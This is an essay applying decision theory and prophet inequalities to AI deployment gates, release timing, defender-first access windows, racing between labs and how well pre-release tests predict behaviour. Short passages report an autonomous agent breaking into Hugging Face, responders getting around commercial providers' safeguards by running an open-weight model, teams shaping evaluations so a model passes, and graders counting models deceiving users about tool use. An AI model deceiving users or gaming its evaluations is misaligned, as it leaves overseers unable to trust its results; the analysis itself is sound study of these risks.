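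An average rate can also hide failures concentrated in one area. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use likelihood ratios in an audit where the auditor chooses each case based on the last one. One system they audited extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent of the time in some categories.

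The method runs two tests side by side. One can establish that the system has a weak spot, and the other can establish that this auditor won't find one. In simulations, an auditor that already knew where the weak spot was could establish it in 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with a poor search strategy often passed systems that had a weak spot. Those passes were statistically correct, because the second test only concerns what that auditor will find, but passing a weak audit is not evidence that a system is robust.

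### A release rule calibrated on past failures

To calculate a likelihood ratio, the developer needs to know how probable each result would be under both hypotheses. That is easy for a count of harmful responses. It is much harder when an AI system keeps revising its work and an automated verifier scores it, because nobody knows what scores a failing system would tend to get.

The release rule in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* avoids this problem by ranking each new score against a reference pool of hard negatives, which are wrong outputs that scored well. If the pool included every wrong output, even a mediocre score would rank high against the obvious failures.

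The guarantee is that on infeasible tasks, meaning those the system can't reliably solve, the probability of releasing anything is at most α. This holds if high scores are no more common among the system's new failures than in the pool. If the system drifts away from the pool, the limit loosens, and it loosens further with each attempt.

The researchers tested the rule on short Python problems, with a small open-weight model making ten attempts at each. The verifier ran 30 tests on every attempt, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. Of the 178 problems held out for the final evaluation, 148 were feasible, meaning at least one of the ten attempts was correct. With α at 10 percent, the rule released a program on 114 of the feasible problems, and all 114 programs were correct. It released nothing on the 30 infeasible problems. On those 30, a rule that relied on the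 model's confidence released wrong programs on 23, and a rule that waited for stable scores released wrong programs on seven.

The comparison with a one-step rule shows why accumulating evidence helps. A perfect score on the 30 visible tests wasn't very strong evidence, because 24 of the 170 hard negatives also had perfect scores. This put a perfect score in about the top 15 percent, so a rule that required a single score in the top 10 percent never released anything. The sequential rule multiplied its total by about 1.56 for each perfect score. On one problem, the program was correct from the second attempt onwards, and the total passed the required 10 on the seventh.

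This is a good result, but a small test of the safety guarantee. Zero false releases in 30 problems could easily happen even if the true rate were 5 percent. Applying the same method to whole models would be harder, because the developer would need a pool of harmful models that had done well in evaluations, and there can't be many of those.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

A rule can stop an evaluation early without limiting wrong approvals. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a method from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Optstop ends an evaluation once it has estimated the model's score precisely enough, for example when the range of plausible scores is less than five percentage points wide.

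In nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials, optstop would have cut between 57 and 97 percent of the trials while changing the final score by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch distinguishes this approach from rules that stop when the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and argues that precision is the natural goal when measuring how well a model performs.

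A deployment gate has to give a yes-or-no answer, though, and a five-point range is too wide to separate a harmful-response rate of 2 percent from one of 0.5 percent. Optstop requires a range five times narrower when the measured rate falls below 1 percent, so that it doesn't stop before a rare event has had a chance to occur. But a narrow range can still miss the true value. In one simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. A developer could sensibly use optstop to decide how much to spend on measuring a model, but would need a separate rule for approving the model.

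### Replacing a model already in use

None of these methods accounts for what a good model is worth, but *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) does. In its setting, a firm already uses one predictive model, the incumbent, when a new source of data becomes available. The firm trains a challenger that can use the new data, and at each review it can switch to the challenger, discard it, or keep collecting data. Switching and discarding are both final.

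The challenger improves as the data accumulate, so it isn't quite the fixed unknown of reading C. But the firm is still judging a single line of development, and what it learned at earlier reviews remains useful. If it switches at time *t* out of a total of *T* periods, its gain before costs is

*n* × (*T* − *t*) × *G*(*t*),

where *n* is the number of cases per period and *G*(*t*) is the challenger's advantage on each one. Waiting increases the advantage but leaves less time to enjoy it.

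Digalakis and colleagues compare the firm with an oracle that, like a prophet, has full foresight. They measure the firm's loss, or regret, as the difference between the two. They prove that over a horizon of *T* periods, a firm can limit its expected regret to the order of *T*^(2/3) × √(log *T*) without knowing how fast the challenger will improve. To do this, it must wait roughly *T*^(2/3) periods and then choose reliably between switching and discarding. If we ignore the logarithm, a horizon eight times as long leads to four times the regret, so the loss per period halves.

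The prophet inequality's guarantee, by contrast, stays at one half however many offers there are, because the offers are independent and the decider learns nothing about the next one from those already seen. The firm's loss per period shrinks because it learns more about the same challenger from each new batch of data. However, the result for the firm describes how regret grows over a long horizon without quantifying it. It also assumes that the gain or loss on any single case is limited, which suits a lender with thousands of small loans better than a developer worried about one catastrophe.

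In a standard stopping model, rewards arrive at random from outside, and the decider can only take them or leave them. Digalakis and colleagues didn't use one because the gains and costs in their problem depend on how much data the firm has collected. The same objection applies to treating rounds of safety testing as offers, since the developer decides how many tests to run.

They tried several rules on 705,302 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The incumbent used seven facts about each loan and borrower, and the challenger used 29. The firm had eight chances to review the challenger, the first after 500 loans and the last after 127,500. A rule based only on current performance sometimes discarded a good challenger because the early estimates were noisy. A single review on a fixed date worked well only if the date was right, and the best date was the fourth review in one scenario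 and the sixth in another. The most reliable rule projected the recent trend forward, with an allowance for error, and came close to the oracle in both scenarios. The researchers left out three variables, including the interest rate, and this increased the challenger's advantage. The study is therefore better evidence about which rule to use than about how often switching is worthwhile.

### Which errors are worth their cost

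So far we have used a 5 percent limit without explaining why it should not be 1 or 20 percent. Medical trials conventionally allow a 5 percent chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing one that is better. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) argues that the theory of testing gives no reason for choosing these figures and does not account for how much patients lose from each kind of mistake.

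*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) includes a simple example of Manski's. If the old treatment is better, patients lose an average of two thirds of a year of life when it is wrongly replaced, so a 5 percent chance of this error gives an expected loss of one thirtieth of a year. If the new treatment is better, they lose four years when it is wrongly rejected, so a 20 percent chance of that error gives an expected loss of four fifths of a year. With these conventional error rates, the second expected loss is 24 times the first. Swapping the rates would reduce the larger loss to a fifth of a year.

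We can do the same calculation for our gate. Suppose the developer can run only 198 trials and approves the model only if every response is clean. It will then approve a model with a 2 percent failure rate 1.8 percent of the time, and halt a model with a 0.5 percent failure rate 63 percent of the time. The two expected losses are equal only if a wrong approval is about 34 times as bad as a wrong halt. That ratio is probably far too low for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, so the test is too lenient for it, but the same test is much too strict for a model that is occasionally rude to customers.

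Manski recommends choosing the procedure that makes the largest expected loss as small as possible, which requires some estimate of the losses. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) defends conventional testing on the grounds that such an estimate may not exist. Its example is the loss from wrongly concluding that the planet is warming, which is intractable and differs from one decision to another, so it seems reasonable just to aim for few false positives. An AI developer could say much the same about the harm from a future model. That is a fair reason not to claim precise figures, but a developer that sets an error limit and a testing budget is still trading one kind of loss against the other. It can at least calculate how much of one it accepts to reduce the other, as we did above, and ask whether that seems sensible.

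The testing budget matters as much as the limit on wrong approvals. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a regulator that approves a drug once a running total of evidence reaches a fixed level, which limits wrong approvals in the same way as our ratio of 20. But the company pays for the trials and may abandon a promising drug because proving its worth would cost too much. In simulations using data on antibiotics, a sequential procedure partly subsidised by the regulator increased the benefit to society by more than 35 percent over standard trials. An AI developer usually pays for the tests and makes the decision itself, and a limit on wrong approvals doesn't determine how long it should keep testing a promising model while people go without it.

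## The case that a gate is a decision about when to release

On reading B, the developer has one model, and each offer is a possible release date. After releasing the model, the developer can no longer hold it back in response to later evidence. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open option value. A developer that releases too soon forgoes the value of what it would have learned by waiting, minus the losses the delay would have caused.

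### What waiting is worth

Suppose releasing a model has a 0.9 probability of producing a benefit of 100 and a 0.1 probability of producing a loss of 500. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average. Alternatively, the developer could spend a few months finding out whether the model is good or bad, and release it only if it is good. If the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 on average.

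When waiting reveals the payoff *V* completely, the option value before counting any delay is

E[max(*V*, 0)] − max(E[*V*], 0).

The first term is the developer's average payoff if it knew the payoff before deciding, and the second is the best average payoff it can get by deciding now. The difference here is 90 − 40 = 50. Delay reduces the payoff by 9 on average, because the developer gives up 10 units whenever the model is good. A developer that releases immediately therefore loses 50 − 9 = 41.

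Competition can make releasing now the better choice. If a rival launches during the wait and the developer loses 60 percent of the benefit instead of a tenth, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 40 = 36, which is less than the value of releasing now. If the developer isn't sure that the rival will launch, it should still wait unless the chance of a launch is above about 91 percent.

The same reasoning applies to any investment that is hard to undo. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies it to firms deciding whether to adopt AI, and shows that more uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even if the average payoff stays the same. For example, if our model paid 200 or −1,400 with the same probabilities as before, releasing now would still be worth 40, but waiting would be worth 162.

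Tewari also considers a third choice, a limited pilot, which beats waiting only if the value of what is learned from it outweighs its drawbacks. Waiting alone may provide no new information. If our developer waits and its tests can't tell a good model from a harmful one, it gives up 9 units and gains nothing.

### Giving defenders a head start

Delay can also help when the developer learns nothing, because other people can use the time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this for cybersecurity, where the same AI model can help a software vendor fix a flaw and help a criminal exploit it.

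The game has three players: a lab, a defender and an adversary. The lab moves first and chooses a window, the number of weeks during which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The lab can also withhold the model from both the defender and the adversary.

The defender and the adversary then race. The adversary must find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. Once a patch is out, the adversary can also study it to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

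The success rates for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners before public release, show why a head start matters. The researchers put the weekly chance of success at 31 percent for finding a flaw, 26 percent for building an exploit, 31 percent for writing a patch and 37 percent for testing one. The average wait for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its probability. With the new model, the adversary therefore needs about seven weeks to get a working exploit, and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. But if the adversary has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12 weeks, and the defender usually has time to ship first.

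In the full game, upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender hardly better off. The lab's best choice for Mythos Preview was a window of 24 weeks, which brought the frequency back to 0.27. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus 0.05 units for each week of delay. One unit is the damage from exploiting an unpatched flaw for a week. The window therefore subtracted 1.2 units from the lab's payoff for delay and added about 3.5 to the defender's welfare.

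Landolt and colleagues then varied the success rates to reflect their uncertainty. A defender-first window was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws, depending on which model was replacing which. However, the rates were not measured but estimated from benchmark results by five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. The researchers also had no public data on what delay costs a lab, so they tried a range of costs and chose one at which a limited window is best. They say that the game identifies a strategy and not a precise duration, and the 168 days shouldn't carry much weight. With one flaw to fix instead of two, the best window is only 12 weeks.

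There is some evidence that defenders use a head start. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. That count doesn't measure how many attacks the early access prevented.

### When withholding delays the wrong people

A head start is worth much less if the adversary can get a similar model elsewhere. It might steal one, copy one by training on its answers, or download a foreign one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out the chance that defenders have their protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

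μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which the adversary finds substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries just over a year. A 168-day window gives defenders a 58 percent chance of being ready in time, and an endless window raises that only to 72 percent. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance would be at most one in nine, however long the window.

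Withholding a model can even delay defenders more than attackers, since a state agency has ways of getting a model that a small hospital doesn't. Commey describes an incident in July 2026, when an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which it ran on its own machines. This is only one case, but it shows how a restriction can hinder defenders while they are responding to an attack.

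Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Under the baseline assumptions, a defender-first window of 1.72 years is slightly better than releasing open weights with safeguards immediately. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards are best in 44 percent, the window in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent, and open weights with few restrictions in 7 percent. These shares depend heavily on how widely Commey lets the assumptions vary. Controlled access is best in 8 percent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32 percent with wider ones.

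The most important unknown is how quickly adversaries find substitutes. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap is a fair guide, the 168-day window would end about when an open substitute appeared. But Commey points out that the gap between release dates isn't the same as the time a particular attacker needs.

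### Racing to release first

So far the rival has only taken some of the benefit. It can also release something dangerous itself, which changes what a developer achieves by holding back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two rivals that are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every kind of human cognitive work. The system is worth *V* and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both sides suffer harm *D*. Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost *I* and takes the whole prize:

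leader's payoff = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)*D*.

The difference between them is π*V* − *I*, which doesn't contain *D*. Each side therefore prefers to lead whenever the expected prize covers the investment, however bad a failure would be.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, the chance of safety is 0.9 and the harm to each side is 2,000, ignoring the investment. The leader expects to lose 110 and the follower 200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. If the harm rises to 20,000, leading is still better by 90.

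This result depends on the rival being certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. If holding back has some chance of stopping the rival, the size of the harm matters again. In the example with a harm of 2,000, holding back is worthwhile if it prevents the rival's release more than 45 percent of the time. With a harm of 20,000, the threshold is 4.5 percent. Tan's game also starts with the race already under way. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that cooperation can be stable when the sides first choose whether to race.

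*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful about companies. When two profit-maximising firms are level, both pause if their capabilities are only a little above what safety research can support, and both race if their capabilities are far above it. Here a greater hazard does favour pausing, presumably because each firm can respond to the other. But racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

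If firms do release too early, gates that require a certain level of safety may work better than gates that impose a fixed wait. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), competing firms release before the best date for society. A mandatory delay makes the released models worse, because firms rush to announce them and stop improving them once the waiting period begins. A minimum quality standard can produce the best outcome.

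### Whose payoff the developer counts

In the first example, the developer received all of the benefit and bore all of the harm. Suppose instead that it still receives the whole benefit of 100 but bears only a tenth of the harm of 500. Releasing now is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 to the developer, while waiting is still worth 81, so it releases now. The public's expected payoff falls from 81 to 40. The developer would wait only if it had to bear at least 18 percent of the harm.

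A bound on the developer's own loss doesn't limit the public's loss. A prophet with the same private interests would average 90, so the developer earns 94 percent of the prophet's average. If the harm to the world were 5,000 and the developer still lost only 50, the developer would earn the same 94 percent, but the public's expected loss would be 410. The half guarantee also covers only the payoffs that the decider counts.

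Private interests don't always favour early release. Commey argues that a lab may restrict a model for too long because subscriptions and usage data are profitable, or release it too openly because this undercuts a competitor. The lab in *The Oracle's Gambit* is unusually public-spirited because it counts the defender's welfare in full, but Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the lab's window may still be too short for society because the lab also counts its own cost of delay.

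Liability could bring the two payoffs closer together. Tan proposes that whoever deploys first should post collateral and forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to be 2*D* to match the harm to both sides. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, though a smaller sum would still discourage early deployment. Sharing the prize with the runner-up would also make going first less attractive.

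### How long a careful planner would wait

Bostrom counts the interests of everyone now alive and mostly finds that they don't favor a very long delay. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it goes well and medicine can stop ageing. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

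If safety research can reduce the risk, it may be better to wait, but people die in the meantime. In a simplified version, one person in 40 dies each year and the risk starts at 50 percent. A person benefits only if they are alive at the launch and the launch goes well. The chance of both is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *s*), where *m* is the death rate and *s* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

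| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.1 years |
| 50% | 3.5% | 3.8 years |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.7 years |

Waiting adds too little safety to be worthwhile when progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough when progress is very fast. Bostrom's fuller models show the same pattern, with most delays lasting less than ten years. But he finds longer waits optimal when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow, or when medicine has already cut death rates and people have less reason to hurry. If the risk is extreme and nothing reduces it, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

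Another of his models is closer to a deployment gate. The initial risk is unknown and could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. Under the best policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing.

The preference for short delays depends heavily on Bostrom's choice to leave out future generations. He showed in earlier work that very long delays can be justified for their sake if the delays make extinction less likely. He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by driving development into military programmes, or by letting computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends.

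### A best policy or a guarantee

Most of these models give the best policy for someone with particular beliefs, and that policy can do very badly if the beliefs are wrong. In our first example, waiting is better if the chance of harm is above about 2 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 1 percent will release now and expect to earn 94. If the true chance is 30 percent, its average payoff will be −80, and the average loss grows without limit as the harm gets larger. The prophet inequality is appealing because its guarantee holds for every set of independent, non-negative offers, although the decider still has to know enough about them to set a threshold.

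Some timing models do come with guarantees. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator that doesn't know what a firm has learned about its technology or how much the firm cares about harm to others. The regulator works out the path it would choose with its own information, forbids the firm to go faster, and adjusts the limit as it learns more. A firm that knows more may choose to go slower. They prove that this can't leave the public worse off on average than if the regulator had chosen the path itself, and no other rule has a better worst case.

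Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) shows that rules without the best worst-case guarantee can sometimes perform arbitrarily badly. But the paper assumes that the regulator and the firm start with the same beliefs about how likely the technology is to be harmful, so its guarantee doesn't cover errors in those beliefs.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay of no more than a year, which is about how long a rival would need to catch up. That depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, no rule can guarantee both if safety research might be less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes.

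Gan also constructs a rule that works down to 0.69 times the assumed productivity. Under this rule, the lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its normal development path a year late, putting all its spare computing power into safety. At 0.69, this leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. If safety research might be worth almost nothing, no such guarantee is possible.

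*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) comes closest to using a prophet as the benchmark. It compares each rule with what a regulator could have achieved by knowing the safety technology in advance, and chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

In our first example, a developer that releases now loses nothing relative to a prophet if the model is good and 500 if it is harmful. A developer that waits loses 10 if the model is good and nothing if it is harmful. So as long as testing reveals which kind of model it is, waiting caps the loss at 10, whatever the probability of harm. If a rival would take 60 percent of the benefit, the cap rises to 60, still far below 500. Under the original beliefs, waiting would then yield 36 on average, compared with 40 for releasing now, so the developer would be giving up 4 units on average to protect itself in case its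 10 percent estimate of the probability of harm is wrong.

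## Does the gate see the true payoff, and can the payoff be negative?

The prophet inequality assumes that the decider learns exactly what an offer is worth before accepting or refusing it. A bicycle seller does, because the offer is a sum of money. A developer at a deployment gate has only an evaluation result, and the payoff depends on what happens after people start using the model. That payoff can also be a large loss. The developer still has some guarantee if it faces only one of these problems, but it can have none if it faces both.

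### Replacing each payoff with its expected value

In *A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities*, Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (2001) analyzed the case where the decider sees only a noisy signal of each payoff. In their example, a firm hiring a typist interviews one applicant a day, sets each a sample task and decides on the spot, but it cares about how well the typist will work in the long run.

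Let *X*ᵢ be the payoff of candidate *i* and *Z*ᵢ its evaluation result. Suppose that one candidate's payoff and result give no information about another's, and that the developer knows how results and payoffs go together. It can then calculate

*W*ᵢ = E[*X*ᵢ | *Z*ᵢ],

which is the average payoff of a candidate with that result.

Accepting candidate *i* is worth *W*ᵢ on average, whatever the other candidates' results were. A stopping rule therefore earns the same on average as it would if the offers were worth *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on. The noise-limited prophet, who sees all the results in advance but not the payoffs, picks the candidate with the largest *W*. The developer and this prophet are therefore playing the classic game with *W* in place of the payoff. Two different results can give the same *W*, so the developer knows slightly more than *W*, but the extra detail is unrelated to later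 candidates and is no more useful than a coin toss.

Every bound for independent offers therefore still holds, including the half guarantee, the (*b* − *a*)/4 cap on the difference, and the bounds with a fee for each look. The evaluation result can be a collection of benchmark scores and testers' reports rather than a single number, as long as the developer can turn it into an expected payoff.

In the running example, suppose the tests of candidates 2 and 3 give the right answer only 80 percent of the time. Candidate 1 is still worth 40 for certain. Candidate 2 is worth 80 on average if it passes and 20 if it fails. Candidate 3 passes 32 percent of the time, and half of those passes are false, so it is worth 100 on average when it passes. If it fails, it is worth about 12. The best rule skips candidate 1, ships candidate 2 if it passes, and otherwise ships candidate 3.

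| Test of candidates 2 and 3 | Best rule | Noise-limited prophet | All-knowing prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 70 | 96 | 96 |
| Right 80% of the time | 60 | 72.8 | 96 |
| Useless | 50 | 50 | 96 |

As the test gets worse, the developer earns less, but its share of the noise-limited prophet's payoff rises from 73 to 82 to 100 percent. The share reaches 100 percent when the test is useless, because seeing the results in advance then gives the prophet no advantage. The guarantee covers the loss from deciding in sequence but not the loss from measuring badly, so a developer could match this prophet perfectly and still have terrible evaluations.

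### Competing with a prophet who knows the payoffs

The all-knowing prophet sees the true payoffs, so the comparison includes both kinds of loss. Suppose there are ten candidates, each worth 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the test is useless. The developer can't do better than pick one blindly, which earns 0.01 on average. The all-knowing prophet picks a good candidate whenever there is one, which earns 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.0956 on average. The developer therefore gets a little over a tenth of what the prophet gets. As good candidates become rarer, this share falls towards one tenth, or 1/*n* with *n* candidates.

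If no payoff is negative, a developer with *n* candidates can guarantee itself, on average, at least 1/*n* of the all-knowing prophet's payoff, even if its tests are worthless. It can ignore the tests and ship the candidate with the highest average payoff. The prophet's pick is never worth more than all the candidates added together, and their total is on average at most *n* times the highest average. The guarantee is a third with three candidates, which is not much worse than a half, but only 1 percent with a hundred.

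In *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations*, Kim and Perchet (2026) prove that the guaranteed share can fall to zero as the number of candidates grows, even when the test is informative and the distributions are known. In their construction, good candidates become rarer as the sequence gets longer, while the noise in the scores stays the same.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being good, and a good candidate scores one standard deviation higher on average than a bad one. The best score is usually a little above 3 standard deviations, because so many bad candidates have a chance of a lucky result. A score of 3 is about 12 times as likely from a good candidate as from a bad one, but that only raises the chance that the candidate is good from 0.1 percent to about 1.2 percent. Even someone who saw every score before choosing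 would find a good candidate less than 2 percent of the time, while the prophet, who knows which candidates are good, would find one 63 percent of the time.

Kim and Perchet also show how learning can restore the guarantee. In their model, the developer sees each candidate's features and a noisy reading of its payoff. The payoff is a weighted sum of the features, but the developer doesn't know the weights. It passes over the first candidates to estimate the weights, then sets a threshold and ships the first candidate whose payoff, cautiously estimated, exceeds it. If all the candidates come from the same distribution and the prophet's payoff doesn't shrink too fast, the developer's payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the prophet's.

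This works because the features determine the payoff exactly, so once the developer knows the weights, it no longer needs the noisy readings. It is hard to say what such features would be for a frontier model, and they would probably leave something out. The method also uses many candidates for learning, more than 2,000 in a simulation with 100,000 offers and only two features.

Having to learn reduces the achievable payoff even more when the candidates have different distributions. Kim and Perchet give a case with ten unknown weights where no rule can get more than a tenth of the prophet's payoff, even without noise, because the developer can't learn the weights before the good offers have gone. They recover the one-half guarantee only by barring the prophet from the early offers too, or by letting the developer go back to them once.

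### Harm the developer can see, and harm it can't

So far no payoff has been negative. If the developer can see the harm, negative payoffs make no difference to the theorem. Suppose a candidate would have a payoff of −500 and the evaluation shows this exactly. The developer halts it and gets zero, and so would a prophet. We can therefore replace every negative payoff with zero before the game starts, and the half guarantee holds for the new payoffs.

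The same trick works with noisy results if we apply it to the expected payoffs. A candidate that might do harm but has a positive expected payoff is already an acceptable offer, since Assaf and colleagues require only that *W* isn't negative. If *W* is negative, the developer halts and we count the offer as zero. The developer is still guaranteed half of what the noise-limited prophet earns.

Against the all-knowing prophet, hidden harm destroys the guarantee completely. Take a single candidate with a 0.99 probability of a benefit of 100 and a 0.01 probability of a harm of 10,000, and suppose no test can tell which it will be. Its expected payoff is

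0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1.

The developer halts and earns nothing, while the all-knowing prophet releases the model in the 99 percent of cases where it is good and averages 99. The developer's share of the prophet's average is therefore zero. The floor of 1/*n* no longer holds either, because it relied on the developer being able to ship the candidate with the best average payoff without ever making a loss.

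The noise-limited prophet would also halt this candidate and get zero, so the developer's guaranteed half of that prophet's payoff is also zero. With negative payoffs replaced by zero, the payoffs lie between 0 and 100. The difference bound would then cap the loss at 25 if the developer could see the payoffs, but here the loss is 99.

A fairly ordinary test would recover most of this. Suppose the test wrongly fails 5 percent of good models and misses some share of the harmful ones. The table gives the developer's average payoff if it releases the models that pass, or halts everything when that is better.

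| Harm if the model is bad | Test misses 50% | Test misses 10% | Test misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44 | 84 | 93 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The all-knowing prophet earns 99 in every row. When the harm is 10,000, a test that misses half of the bad models still gets the developer 44 percent of the prophet's payoff. When the harm is a million, the developer should halt everything, because even a test that catches 99 percent of the bad models isn't good enough. The value of a gate therefore depends heavily on how accurate its tests are relative to the worst harm it has to rule out.

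### When something has to be released

All of this relies on being able to halt. Suppose a developer has to replace a model that has a serious security flaw, and can't switch the service off. The developer must ship one of the possible replacements and wants to do as little harm as it can. It is then like the traveller who has to buy a plane ticket, for whom no strategy can guarantee a price within a fixed multiple of the prophet's.

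Livanos and Mehta (2023), in *Prophet Inequalities for Cost Minimization*, explain why the ordinary theorem doesn't cover costs treated as negative payoffs. A decider offered only negative payoffs can refuse them all and get zero, but a decider minimizing costs must take the last offer if it reaches it, however bad it is. In their example, two offers come from the same distribution, where the chance of a cost above *x* is 1/*x* for *x* above 1. The prophet's expected cost is 2. Any rule the decider follows has an infinite expected cost, because the second offer has an infinite expected cost whenever the decider refuses the first, and always taking the first also has an infinite expected cost.

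They also show that, with enough offers, the best rule incurs at most twice the prophet's cost if costs are independent and identically distributed with a rising hazard rate. A rising hazard rate means that the further up the scale we go without reaching the cost, the more likely it is to turn up soon. This condition rules out heavy tails, which are what people fear when they talk about catastrophic harm.

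Another option is to limit how much costs can vary. Li and Wu (2026), in *Minimization Prophet Inequality with Bounded Costs*, assume that every cost lies between 1 and *b*, as plane tickets might all cost between $300 and $3,000. If the *n* costs come from the same distribution, the decider pays at most

*b* to the power (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ

times as much as the prophet. The exponent is one quarter for two offers and rises towards 1/*e*, or about 0.37. With *b* equal to 10, as for the plane tickets, the decider never pays more than 2.34 times the prophet's average.

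The decider needs to know only *b* and the number of offers, not the distribution. With many offers and *b* equal to 10, the threshold starts at about 2.3 times the lowest possible cost, reaches about 4 times halfway through, and ends at 10 times, where the decider accepts any offer.

If the distributions differ, the ratio can grow in proportion to √*b*, and a single threshold keeps it to 2√*b* or less. That bound is about 6 when *b* is 10, but 2,000 when the worst release would be a million times as harmful as the mildest. A guarantee of at most 2,000 times the unavoidable harm is of little use. A developer gains far more from keeping the option to halt than from any of these rules.

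### Results that someone has designed

The noise in the typist's sample task is accidental, but someone who wants a candidate to pass may deliberately shape what the decider sees. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Robustness of Prophet Inequality to Strategic Reward Signaling*, study a setting where each offer belongs to a player who wants to be chosen, such as a start-up pitching to an investor. The decider announces a threshold, and each player then decides how much to reveal, with the option to be vague but not to lie.

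A player does best by revealing only whether the payoff is above some cutoff, chosen so that the average payoff above it just reaches the decider's threshold. Suppose a payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 70. The player reveals only whether the payoff is above 40, because payoffs between 40 and 100 average 70. The decider then accepts 60 percent of the time, and the accepted payoffs average 70, whereas with full disclosure it would accept 30 percent of the time and they would average 85.

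In the threshold proof, the decider still collects the base but loses the bonus. A threshold of half the prophet's expected payoff now guarantees (1 − 1/*e*)/2, or about 32 percent, of that payoff, instead of half. None of the other standard thresholds guarantees more in general. If all the offers have the same distribution, one of those thresholds still guarantees half.

The decider keeps this much, even though a useless test can reduce its share to 1/*n*, because a player whose average payoff is below the threshold has to reveal something to get chosen at all. A product team that picks its own evaluations to get a model through the gate would be in a similar position, and on these assumptions the damage from that choice is limited.

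Tang and colleagues make generous assumptions, though. They suppose that the decider knows each player's disclosure strategy, that no player misreports a result, and, as in the classic setting, that no payoff is negative. If vague disclosure can hide a large harm, an all-knowing prophet might halt a release even though its average payoff is acceptable.

### How well tests predict behaviour after release

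Some of the best evidence on how noisy evaluations are in practice comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as producing banned content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the same graders counted them again in real traffic.

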